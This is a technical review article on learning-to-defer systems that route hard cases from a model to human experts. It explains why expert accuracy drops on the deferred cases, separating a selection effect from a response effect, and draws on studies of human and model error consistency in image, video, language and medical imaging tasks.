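# Expert accuracy on the hard cases an AI system routes to humans

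## Routing hard cases to an expert, and the assumption that the expert does not change

A routing system divides decisions between a machine-learning model and a human expert. The model decides the cases it is likely to get right, and the expert decides the others. Large online platforms moderate content this way. An algorithm removes the posts that are easy to recognise as forbidden, and a team of moderators reads the rest. Medical screening also suits routing, because specialists' time is scarce and a model can read images cheaply.

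Designers of a system that routes hard cases to an expert need to estimate how accurate the expert will be on those cases. They usually base the estimate on the expert's record on ordinary cases, collected before the system existed. This estimate can be wrong because the system selects which cases reach the expert, and these are often harder than ordinary ones. The expert may also judge the same case differently once a machine chooses the caseload.

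### Two ways to route a screening programme

Diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness, is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by high blood sugar. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye for it from 1 to 5, and a patient graded 3 or higher needs a specialist at once. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) found that doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of photographs when they graded all of them, and an algorithm made errors on about 4% when it did the same. The best division of the photographs between the two lowered the rate to about 3.5%. The division helped because the algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs and far more than its average on a small share of the rest. Sending doctors only that small share also freed enough of their time for several of them to grade each photograph.

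The router is the rule that determines whether the model or the doctor decides each photograph. Handing a photograph to the doctor is called a deferral, and the photographs handed over are the deferred cases. Coverage is the share of photographs that the model decides itself, so a programme that defers 200 of every 1,000 photographs has a coverage of 80%.

In selective prediction, the simplest form of routing, the model abstains whenever its own confidence falls below a cut-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as two functions, one that classifies and one that decides whether to accept the classification. They evaluate it by its coverage, the share of cases it keeps, and by its error rate on those cases. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage and generally lets in more errors, and the curve of error against coverage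 is the system's full performance profile. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) still evaluates selective prediction by coverage and error, neither of which describes the person who receives the abstentions.

Learning to defer accounts for the expert by training a model and a router together on examples of the expert's decisions. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its grade on each of two photographs. One is clear, and doctors are right on 95% of photographs like it. The other is blurred, and doctors are right on 60% of photographs like it. Selective prediction treats the two alike because it uses only the model's confidence. A router trained on doctors' past grades defers the clear photograph to a doctor and leaves the blurred one with the model, whose 80% confidence is higher than the doctors' 60% accuracy.

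Some systems fall between these approaches. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a router for wildlife photographs that uses only the model's score, from 0 to 1, for whether an animal is present. It defers every photograph whose score lies between two thresholds. To set the thresholds, though, they tried pairs from a grid and kept the pair that made the model and human most accurate together, subject to a cap on deferrals. On the stored labels, a single human was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%, and a router with perfect foresight would have reached 99.4%. They chose to defer 1% of the photographs.

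### The system loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave learning to defer the form that later work mostly builds on. Write $x$ for what the model can see of a case, $y$ for the truth, $h(x)$ for the model's answer and $m$ for the expert's answer. The router $r(x)$ equals 1 if it defers the case and 0 if it does not. The system loss is

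$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\big].$$

Each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A case therefore adds one error if the model or expert who decided it got it wrong, and $L$ is the error rate of the two combined. A more general version gives some errors more weight than others and can add a penalty for each consultation.

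The best router follows from treating each case separately. If the model keeps the case, it can do no better than name the most probable answer, and it is right with probability $\max_y P(Y=y\mid X=x)$. If the expert takes the case, the decision is right with probability $P(M=Y\mid X=x)$. The optimal rule picks the larger:

$$r^*(x)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(M=Y\mid X=x)\;\ge\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid X=x).$$

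The router defers to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on a case. The expert may well have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history, and can then be more accurate on that case than even the best possible model.

If the expert's chance of error is the same constant $c$ for every case, the rule becomes a confidence cut-off, and the model answers only when its confidence exceeds $1-c$. A designer who uses one average accuracy for the expert, say 90%, is in effect applying this cruder rule with $c=0.1$.

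Expert time is usually limited. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) represent this limit by minimising the loss under the constraint that the model decides at least a set share of cases. Most methods then score each case by how much more likely the expert is than the model to be right, and defer the cases that score above a threshold.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so a system must estimate them from triples $(x,y,m)$: a case, its true answer and what the expert said. Minimising $L$ directly is computationally hard. Mozannar and Sontag instead give the model one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary answers, and train it on the loss

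$$-\log p_y(x)-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\log p_{\text{defer}}(x),$$

where $p_y$ and $p_{\text{defer}}$ are the shares of probability that the model places on the true answer and on deferring. The left-hand term rewards the true answer. The right-hand term rewards deferral, but only on examples that the expert got right. They prove that this substitute is consistent, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions recovers the optimal rule.

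They also show why the model and the router should be trained together. A model of limited capacity does better if its training concentrates on the cases where the expert is weak. In a simulation built to test this, a version of their method that trained the classifier only on the expert's mistakes was about 6 points more accurate than a router that compared separately trained confidence scores. This specialisation can reduce accuracy if the expert later changes, because the model can be poor on the cases it leaves to the expert.

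In one of their tests, they simulated an expert for a set of small photographs by drawing answers at random from the roughly fifty that crowdworkers had given for each image. This expert was right on 95.2% of all images, including 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. The trained model answered 51.7% of the images itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and deferred the rest to the expert. The combined accuracy was 96.3%. These figures imply that the expert was right on about 93% of the deferred images, two points below its average, even though its behaviour did not change.

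### What the rule holds fixed

In the optimal rule, the expert's accuracy $P(M=Y\mid X=x)$ can vary from case to case but does not depend on the router $r$. The accuracy term does not account for how many other cases the router defers, what kind they are, or whether the expert knows that a router exists.

The derivation fails without this condition. Choosing the better decision-maker for each case minimises the total error only if reassigning one case doesn't change the errors on the others. Suppose an expert reads a little less carefully with every extra deferral. Then deferring the 201st photograph also makes errors more likely on the 200 before it, and the case-by-case comparison leaves out that effect.

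Palomba and colleagues state part of the condition in the language of causal inference. They treat deferral like a medical treatment, with two potential outcomes for each case: whether the model would get it right and whether the expert would. In a footnote, they adopt the standard assumption that one case's outcomes do not depend on which other cases are deferred. For a radiologist, this means that how she reads one scan does not depend on which others are sent to her.

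The expert answers in the training set come from people who were working without a router, so using them also means assuming that the same people will answer the same way with one. Bondi and colleagues found that most earlier work took this for granted or else modelled the human as a perfect maximiser of some stated goal. Five years later, *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a common assumption of the field. Even the 3.5% figure for retinopathy rests on grades that doctors had given independently, with several on file for each evaluation photograph. Raghu and colleagues did allow for change in their theory. They write human error as $f(x,k)$, a function of the case $x$ and the effort $k$ that goes into it, and a router can redistribute that effort.

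Recent work has relaxed the assumption mainly by letting the expert's accuracy vary over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) do this in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, so that the router can prefer the model when the expert is tired. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy women fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In their formulation, the expert's accuracy depends on time but not on which cases the router has sent. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) goes further by making accuracy depend on workload, which a router partly controls.

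### Sensitivity, specificity and threshold

A single accuracy figure combines missed disease and false alarms, and routing can affect the two differently. The table gives the usual measures for an imaginary doctor who reads 500 photographs, 50 of which show disease.

| Measure | Meaning | For this doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence (base rate) | Share of cases that are truly positive | 50 of 500, or 10% |
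| Sensitivity | Share of true positives called positive | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of true negatives called negative | 405 of 450, or 90% |
| Threshold | How much evidence the doctor requires before calling a case positive | A lower one would catch more disease and raise more false alarms |
| Discriminability (d′) | How well the doctor can tell positives from negatives, whatever the threshold | About 2.1 |

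Discriminability comes from signal detection theory, a model of judgement under uncertainty that psychologists use. In this model, every photograph gives the doctor some amount of evidence for disease. Healthy eyes form one bell curve along this scale of evidence, and diseased eyes form another of the same width, further up. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and the threshold is the point above which the doctor says "disease". Converting sensitivity and specificity into positions on a standard bell curve and adding them gives d′, here 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12.

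If the doctor raises the threshold for calling a photograph diseased by half a standard deviation, sensitivity drops to 63% and specificity rises to 96%, while d′ stays the same. Overall accuracy is prevalence times sensitivity, plus the share of negatives times specificity, so it rises from 89% to 93% even though the doctor now misses 18 diseased patients instead of 10. Accuracy can also change with prevalence while the doctor's threshold stays the same. If half the photographs showed disease, the doctor's accuracy at the original threshold would be 85%. Sensitivity and specificity also shift with the mix of patients, a change known as a spectrum effect.

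An experiment with clinicians shows the value of reporting sensitivity and specificity as well as accuracy. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, first without AI and then with it. For one group, the system hid the predictions most likely to mislead and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The clinicians made every decision themselves, so the setup is similar to routing but not identical. On the decisions where a prediction was liable to mislead, sensitivity fell from 69% without AI to 58% when the system said it was abstaining, while specificity was nearly unchanged, at 60% and 59%. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was.

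Misses rose, but false alarms did not fall, as they should have if the clinicians had merely raised their thresholds. This suggests that the clinicians also became worse at telling who needed treatment, although the confidence interval around the false alarm rate, 19% to 68%, is wide enough to hide a substantial change. Either way, clinicians who learn that a model has abstained act differently from clinicians who have no model.

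### Selection effect and response effect

Two different changes can therefore pull an expert's accuracy away from its recorded average. Let $a_0(x)$ be the expert's chance of being right on case $x$ with no router in place, and $a_r(x)$ the same chance once router $r$ is running. The gap between the expert's accuracy on deferred cases and the recorded average splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_r(X)\mid r(X)=1]-\mathbb{E}[a_0(X)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[a_0(X)\mid r(X)=1]-\mathbb{E}[a_0(X)]}_{\text{selection effect}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[a_r(X)-a_0(X)\mid r(X)=1]}_{\text{response effect}}$$

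The selection effect changes the cases while holding the expert fixed, and the response effect changes the expert while holding the deferred cases fixed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algebra to study why a model performs worse in one hospital than in another. One term captures the change in the kinds of patient, and the other captures the change in how patients' features relate to outcomes. In that problem the model is fixed and its environment changes, whereas with a router the correct answer to each case is fixed and the expert changes.

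Suppose an expert is right on 95% of 800 plain cases and 70% of 200 ambiguous ones. That makes 760 + 140 = 900 correct answers out of 1,000, so the system's designer assumes 90% accuracy. The router then defers 150 of the ambiguous cases and 50 of the plain ones. If the expert behaves exactly as before, they get on average 105 of the ambiguous cases and 47.5 of the plain ones right, which is 76.25% of the 200. The selection effect is therefore −13.75 points, and the designer should expect 47 or 48 expert errors instead of 20.

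Suppose next that accuracy on the ambiguous cases falls from 70% to 66% because the expert responds to the new caseload. The number of correct answers falls to 99 + 47.5 = 146.5 out of 200, or 73.25%. The response effect is −3 points, and the total change is −16.75 points.

| | Expert's accuracy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 cases, no router | 90% | |
| The 200 deferred cases, expert unchanged | 76.25% | −13.75 (selection) |
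| The same 200 cases, expert responding | 73.25% | −3 (response) |

The proportions are invented, but even a small response effect can matter a great deal to the routing decision. Suppose the model is right on 68% of the ambiguous cases. The expert is right on 70% according to the recorded labels, so the rule defers to the expert. Once routing has lowered the expert's accuracy to 66%, the expert makes 51 errors on those 150 cases, and the model would have made 48. The router is therefore choosing the less accurate of the two, and its training data don't reveal the error.

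Routing can also make the expert more accurate. An expert with fewer cases may take more care over each, and Bondi and colleagues found that telling people the model had deferred a case, without revealing its prediction, made their answers more accurate.

The clearest way to see a response effect is to hold the cases constant. Pesenti and colleagues nearly did this in a study of 226 members of the public, who sorted images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Each person saw 150 images. The smooth ones always came from the same pool of 135, but their share of the set varied. People were right on 62% of the smooth images when these made up 90% of the set, 72% when they made up half, and 79% when they made up 10%. Since the smooth images came from one pool, a change in difficulty cannot explain the difference. However, the participants were not experts and had only a short briefing,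 so we can infer little about radiologists from the size of the effect.

Ordinary training can learn the selection effect. The expert's recorded answers cover the whole range of cases, including those that a future router will defer, so a designer can run the router over old cases and measure the expert's accuracy on those it would have deferred. In the example, that accuracy is about 76%. Learning to defer can give a more detailed picture by estimating the expert's accuracy as a function of $x$. The practical obstacle is getting enough labels. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that the method requires a human prediction on every training case, which is often not feasible. As a workaround, Mozannar and Sontag tried training a second model on a small labelled set to predict where the expert would err on the rest. Labels run short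 first on hard cases. A sample of 100 from the example would contain about 20 ambiguous cases, and the estimate of the expert's 70% accuracy on them would have a standard error of about 10 points.

A system cannot learn the response effect from case-level labels collected before deployment, however many there are. It would need $a_r(x)$, but every recorded answer is a draw from $a_0(x)$. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes the related point that a model's performance under two conditions can be compared only on inputs that occur in both. For an expert, this comparison requires judgements of the same kinds of case with and without the router.

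Records from after deployment cover only the cases routed to the expert. They would show the 73.25% but would not separate the expert's slip from the effect of case selection. Retraining the router on them would also change the expert's caseload again. The causal estimates of Palomba and colleagues compare the expert's answer with the model's on each deferred case, which shows whether deferring helped under the present router. Estimating how the expert would have judged the same case without a router requires answers from experts working without one.

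## Whether the cases that are hard for a model are hard for experts

The size of the selection effect depends on how closely the router's choices follow the expert's own difficulties. With $a_0(x)$ and $r(x)$ as before, the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases is the mean of $a_0(X)\,r(X)$ divided by the share of cases that the router defers. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so

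$$\mathbb{E}[a_0(X)\mid r(X)=1]=\mathbb{E}[a_0(X)]+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(a_0(X),\,r(X)\big)}{P(r(X)=1)}.$$

The last term is the selection effect. It is zero if the router picks cases at random and negative if it tends to pick cases the expert finds hard. It is positive if the model struggles mostly with cases the expert finds easy, because the expert then does better on the deferred cases than on the whole caseload.

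In the example of 1,000 cases, the expert is right on 90% overall and on 152.5 of the 200 deferred cases. The covariance between a case being deferred and the expert being right is therefore 152.5/1,000 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.0275. Dividing this by the deferral rate of 0.2 gives −0.1375, the same −13.75 points as before.

Dividing by the share deferred means even a weak association can greatly lower the expert's accuracy on deferred cases. In the example, the correlation between a case being deferred and the expert being right on it is only −0.23. If the router deferred 5% of cases instead of 20%, with the same correlation, the expert's accuracy on them would be 30 points below average.

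Expert accuracy on the cases a model routes to humans depends on how often the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for experts. Researchers have measured this overlap for several tasks, and the results vary widely.

### Error consistency

Two people who each get 10% of cases wrong will share a few errors by luck. To measure the overlap beyond luck, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a statistic called error consistency. It ignores which wrong answer each person gave and uses only whether each was right. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the accuracies of two decision-makers who judged the same cases, and let $c_{obs}$ be the share of cases on which both were right or both were wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would on average be

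$$c_{exp}=p_i\,p_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}.$$

This is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, applied here to whether each rater was right or wrong on each case. It equals 1 when both raters succeed and fail on exactly the same cases, 0 when the overlap is what we would expect by chance, and less than 0 when each tends to succeed where the other fails.

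Suppose an expert is right on 90 of 100 cases and a model on 80. Chance agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The table shows κ for different numbers of shared errors, and the expert's accuracy on the 20 cases the model gets wrong.

| Cases both get wrong | Observed agreement | κ | Expert's accuracy on the model's 20 errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0 | 90% |
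| 5 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 50% |

The two right-hand columns move together because the numerator of κ, $c_{obs}-c_{exp}$, is exactly twice the covariance between the two records. For an imaginary router that defers precisely the cases the model gets wrong, the selection effect is therefore

$$-\,\frac{\kappa\,(1-c_{exp})}{2\,(1-p_m)},$$

where $p_m$ is the model's accuracy. With eight shared errors this gives −0.46 × 0.26 / 0.4, or −30 points.

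The table also shows that κ cannot reach 1 when the accuracies differ. In the bottom row, all ten of the expert's errors are on cases the model also got wrong, yet κ is only 0.62. A modest κ can therefore accompany a large selection effect. κ is also an imperfect guide to how a deployed system will change the expert's caseload, because a real router has no record of which cases the model got wrong and usually selects them by the model's confidence.

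### Photographs, video clips and short stories

Most of the measurements come from members of the public doing tasks that need no training. Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ between people and networks was close to zero. The overlap between different people's errors was well above chance, and the overlap between different networks' errors was even higher. If a router had sent people the pictures of these kinds that the networks got wrong, the people would have been about as accurate on them as on the rest.

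Newer vision models have higher κ with people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those models usually train on, reports values of 0.15 to 0.45. The paper reasonably interprets this as a sign that people and machines still behave quite differently, but in the example above, the same range would mean a selection effect of about −10 to −29 points.

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to what routers do, because it relates accuracy to model confidence. It used 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, each labelled by three crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were right on about 82% of the photographs. Thirteen models trained on crowdworkers' labels for other photographs were right on 84.5% to 90%. In straight-line fits, each 10 points of extra model confidence went with a rise of 10 points in the models'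 accuracy and about 1 point in the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were more accurate than the models on the photographs where the models' confidence was low.

When Liu and colleagues sorted the photographs by how long people took to label them, or by how much people disagreed, accuracy fell steeply on the hard ones for both people and models. The relation was much weaker in the other direction, and many of the photographs that the models found hard gave people little trouble.

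Their results also allow a direct calculation of the overlap in errors. The simplest of the thirteen models was right on 85.0% of photographs and one crowdworker on 81.9%, and at least one of the two was right on 95.8%. Both were therefore wrong on 4.2%, compared with 2.7% if their errors had been independent. This gives a κ of about 0.1 and means the crowdworker was right on about 72% of the photographs the model got wrong, ten points below the crowdworker's overall accuracy. A second model was more accurate than the crowdworker overall, at 90%, but by the same calculation it was right on only about 49% of the first model's errors. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a person or second model will do on cases the first model got wrong.

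The ten-point drop is larger than expected from the slope of human accuracy against the model's confidence. If accuracy falls one point for every ten points of confidence, people would be only about 4 points less accurate on photographs where the model's confidence was 40 points below average. Some of the shared errors must be ones that the model made confidently, and a router that acts on confidence would never have deferred them.

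The overlap between human and model errors changes as a task gets harder for people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an existing set of pictures covering 65 combinations of distortion (such as blur, noise and low contrast) and strength, which they ranked by how much each reduced human accuracy. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures, and the models' errors overlapped less with people's errors than people's did with one another's. Under stronger distortion, people's errors became less alike, and at the extreme people did no better than chance and their errors had almost nothing in common. For one older family of networks, consistency with people fell nearly to zero under heavy blur and heavy noise, while some models trained on both pictures and text stayed closer to human errors. No model matched people's errors as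 well as other people did.

Video gives a similar result, with more data per item. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and models could predict if two objects in a short clip of a simulated scene would touch after the clip stopped. It used 1,200 clips, with about 100 human answers for each. The best model was right on 73.2% and people on 74.2%, but the correlation between how hard a clip was for the model and how hard it was for people was only 0.38. On the clips that most people got wrong, people scored 30.7% and the model scored 50.4%, about what guessing would give.

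Li and colleagues report a κ of 0.48 between the model's majority answers and people's, compared with 0.91 between two halves of the human group. These κ values correct for chance agreement on the answers "yes" and "no", so they do not measure error consistency. The model's majority answer matched people's on 73.6% of clips. If each majority was right about 74% of the time, error consistency would be roughly 0.3.

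In the same study, clips that divided people but left the model certain were about three times as common as clips that divided the model but left people certain. A router based on the model's confidence would leave the first group with the model, even though people disagreed about those clips. The researchers also trained each of three models eight times from different random starting points and looked for clips on which the eight versions split nearly evenly. These made up 14% to 17% of the clips for each model, but any two models shared few of them. The overlap was 0.12 on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets of that size would score about 0.08. So replacing one model with another of similar accuracy can send experts a largely different set of cases.

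Overlap has been strongest for language. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 questions to eight language models and to 120 people recruited online, each of whom answered 40. Each question described the beginning and end of a very short story and asked which of two explanations better connected them. The share of models that got a question right correlated at 0.668 with the share of people who did, after adjustment for question length. People were right on 82.5% of the questions that one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, got right and on 47.8% of those it got wrong, where chance was 50%. Their overall score of 78.8% implies that the model failed about 17 of the 160 questions. A router that deferred those 17 would have produced a selection effect of −31 points.

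The correlations of 0.668 and 0.38 are not strictly comparable. Arthur pooled eight different models, which smooths out the quirks of any one of them, while Li and colleagues used repeated trainings of a single model. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2019), an older study of language, found correlations nearer to 0.38. Lalor, Wu and Yu estimated difficulty with the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a person of ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$. They fitted the model once to the answers of 1,000 people and once to those of 1,000 small neural networks, which they had trained on varying amounts of data with varying amounts of error.

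The rank correlation between human and machine difficulty was 0.41 for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 0.33 for judging whether a film review was positive. More complex networks raised these to 0.50 and 0.39, a hint that the deferred cases may become harder for people as models improve. When Lalor and colleagues split the people into two halves and estimated difficulty from each, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.99. The difficulty of an item for people was therefore very stable, and its difficulty for machines only partly matched it.

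### Doctors on the cases a model is unsure of

None of those people were specialists working in their own field, and there is much less evidence on trained experts. The most useful study is *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023), in which nine physicians looked for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. They rated X-rays from a set of 414 on a scale from 1 (confidently absent) to 8 (confidently present). The model gave a probability for each X-ray, and the researchers counted its output as uncertain when that probability fell between 0.357 and 0.643, equivalent to a 4 or 5 on the physicians' scale.

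The X-rays the model was uncertain about, 20.8% of the total, were also harder for physicians, who were right on 69.8% of them and 80.8% of all X-rays. The selection effect is thus −11 points, and the covariance is −0.110 × 0.208, or about −0.023. The physicians rated the X-rays with no router in place, so this drop includes no response effect. The model's own accuracy fell more than twice as far, from 84.7% to 59.6%.

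This drop halves the benefit of deferral. A designer who assumed that the physicians would be right on 80.8% of the deferred X-rays would expect them to beat the model there by 21 points, a gain of 4.4 points over the whole set. The real margin was 10 points, a gain of 2.1 over the whole set, and combined accuracy did rise by about that much, from 84.7% to 86.9%. With 414 X-rays the numbers are rough, and the confidence intervals for physicians and model on the uncertain X-rays (62% to 77% and 50% to 70%) overlap.

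The physicians and the model mostly doubted different X-rays. The physicians were unsure of 5.6% on average, and both they and the model were unsure of 1.7%, compared with the 1.2% expected if their doubts were independent. On the X-rays that the physicians doubted, the model was right 79.4% of the time and the physicians 62.6%. But a few of the nine physicians were confident with little regard to whether they were right, so these figures don't show that the physicians and the model found almost entirely different X-rays difficult. Disagreement among colleagues is probably a better sign of difficulty. On the quarter of X-rays where at least two of the other physicians dissented from the majority, physicians were right on 70.2% and the model on 67.8%. On the rest, the figures were 84.4% and 89.9%. The pattern is lopsided in the same way as with the small photographs, because the X-rays that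 divided the physicians were also hard for the model.

*Machine learning combined with radiomics and deep learning features*, a small study of ovarian tumours on CT scans, reports a few similar counts. The model was right on 82% of tumours, and three junior radiologists were right on 66% on average. The model got four tumours wrong that all three juniors got right, and the model and all three juniors were all wrong on only one tumour. Although the juniors were much less accurate overall, they could have corrected several of the model's errors. These five tumours are too few to estimate a rate.

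For eye disease, the group that divided retinal photographs between doctors and an algorithm had earlier studied which photographs doctors would disagree about. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, started from a collection in which most photographs had grades from one to three doctors. On more than 20% of the photographs, the grades fell on both sides of the line between patients who need a specialist at once and patients who do not. The researchers scored disagreement as the chance that two grades drawn at random would differ,

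$$U=1-\sum_{l}\hat p_l^{\,2},$$

where $\hat p_l$ is the share of doctors who gave grade $l$. If two doctors out of three agree, $U$ is 1 − 4/9 − 1/9, or 0.44.

One way to predict this disagreement from the photograph was to train an ordinary classifier on the doctors' grades and use the spread of its output, which is close to what a confidence-based router does. The other was to train a model to predict the disagreement itself. Each method was scored by how often it ranked a photograph with high disagreement above one with low disagreement, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier's spread scored 73.4%, or 76.6% in a strengthened version, and direct prediction did slightly better at 78.1%. A classifier's uncertainty is therefore a fair indicator of where doctors will disagree.

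The next table shows the drops for the studies where they can be calculated. The 72% figure is derived from published accuracies, as above.

| Source | Who judged | Accuracy on all cases | The model's hard cases | Accuracy on those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farzaneh and colleagues | Physicians | 80.8% | X-rays the model was unsure of | 69.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | A crowdworker | 81.9% | Photographs the model got wrong | 72% |
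| Arthur | Members of the public | 78.8% | Questions the model got wrong | 47.8% |

Accuracy fell on the hard cases in all three tasks, and a designer who used the overall figure would have overestimated it by 10 points or more. The drop on the story questions was three times as large as the others, so a correction from one task could not be applied to another.

### Why the overlap varies

A case can be hard because the information needed to decide it isn't there. A scan may be too blurred for anyone to read, or a tumour too small to show up. The clearest example is the extreme distortions that Xu and colleagues studied, where people who could name nearly every clean picture could only guess at the distorted ones. If most of the cases a model is unsure about are like these, the expert's accuracy will fall along with the model's, and deferral will gain little.

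Sometimes the model lacks information that the expert has, such as a patient's history. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. Each case has a number $o$, which averages about +1 for diseased patients and −1 for healthy ones. The two groups are the same size, and $o$ has a spread of 1 in each. The doctor sees $o$, but the model is given only its absolute value, $|o|$.

A patient with $|o|=3$ is equally likely to have +3 or −3, so the model's confidence is 50%. The doctor, who knows the sign, is over 99% sure either way. The model's confidence is also 50% for a patient with $|o|=0.1$, but here the doctor is only 55% sure. Because the model's confidence is the same for every patient, it can't be used to predict which of them the doctor will find hard. A model trained directly on doctors' disagreement could learn that disagreement is rare at $|o|=3$ and common at $|o|=0.1$,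 because it depends only on the size of the number. Their proof uses the same reasoning. The classifier averages over the information it lacks before measuring uncertainty, which overstates the doctors' uncertainty.

Gaps in a model's training make cases hard for the model alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on photographs and found that they identified silhouettes correctly 54% of the time, compared with 75% for people. The videos in Li and colleagues' study may have exposed a similar weakness. The model and people gave different answers on 10.5% of clips in which the objects had already touched by the end, and on 26.8% of clips in which the viewer had to work out what would happen next. Li and colleagues suspect that people imagine the scene running forward while the models rely on regularities in what is visible. They found that facts about the unseen outcome predicted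 where models and people would differ and that facts about the visible scene did not, but they call this only suggestive because the facts about the outcome are closely tied to the correct answer. Where such gaps cause most of the model's uncertainty, an expert can judge the deferred cases with close to normal accuracy.

Errors in the answer key also make an expert and a model appear to find the same cases hard. Suppose each errs independently on 5% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, so that κ should be 0, but the answer key is wrong on 40 of the cases. On those 40, the key marks true answers wrong, and the expert and the model usually both give the true answer. The key therefore marks each of them wrong on about 86 cases, about 38 of which are the same. The measured κ is 0.40. The expert's measured accuracy on the cases where the key marks the model wrong is 55%, although the expert's real accuracy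 on them is 95%.

This could account for some of the overlap in the story questions. People wrote the stories and the explanations, and a computer filter kept the pairs of explanations that were hardest to tell apart. Where most models and about half of the people choose the "wrong" explanation, the question may have no good answer, or the answer key may be mistaken. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models reason through the questions instead of recalling memorised answers. Both readings could be true, and the data don't show how much each contributes.

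In medicine, the difficulty is usually that experts disagree, and often the only answer key is other doctors' opinions. Farzaneh and colleagues scored each physician against the pooled judgement of the others, so on a disputed X-ray a physician could be marked wrong just for siding with the minority. This may explain some of the 11-point drop. Raghu and colleagues cite a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. Discussion can settle some disputes. In one of Raghu and colleagues' examples, doctors individually gave a photograph widely different grades, but agreed after discussing it that the eye showed no disease.

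Leaving disputed cases out of a test makes estimates of expert accuracy too high. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), four junior radiologists read mammograms with and without help from a model. The 600 test cases excluded any that expert radiologists had first rated "probably benign", a category that calls for a follow-up scan in a few months. The remaining cases have clear outcomes, which makes them easier to score. But the exclusion also removes many of the mammograms that would have been hard for both the experts and the model, so expert accuracy on the remaining 600 would be higher than in a working clinic.

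### Routing on confidence and routing on a comparison

Let $b(x)$ be the model's chance of being right on case $x$. When only a limited number of cases can be deferred, a confidence-based router defers those where $b(x)$ is smallest, and a router that compares the model with the expert defers those where $a_0(x)-b(x)$ is largest.

The cases where the model is least accurate are often nearly the same as those where the expert has the largest advantage over it. If the expert's accuracy rises with the model's in a straight line, $a_0=\alpha+\beta b$, then the expert's advantage is $\alpha-(1-\beta)b$. Whenever $\beta$ is below 1, this is largest where $b$ is smallest, so deferring by either measure sends the expert the same cases. Liu and colleagues found a slope of 0.11 for people classifying photographs, so on average it is right to send people the model's least confident cases first. When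 they gave a crowdworker the photographs on which the simplest model's confidence was 60% or less, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.1%, even though the crowdworker was worse than the model overall. On chest X-rays, deferring on confidence did about as well as a weighted average of the physician's and the model's ratings (86.9% and 87.1%), and the average required a physician to read every X-ray.

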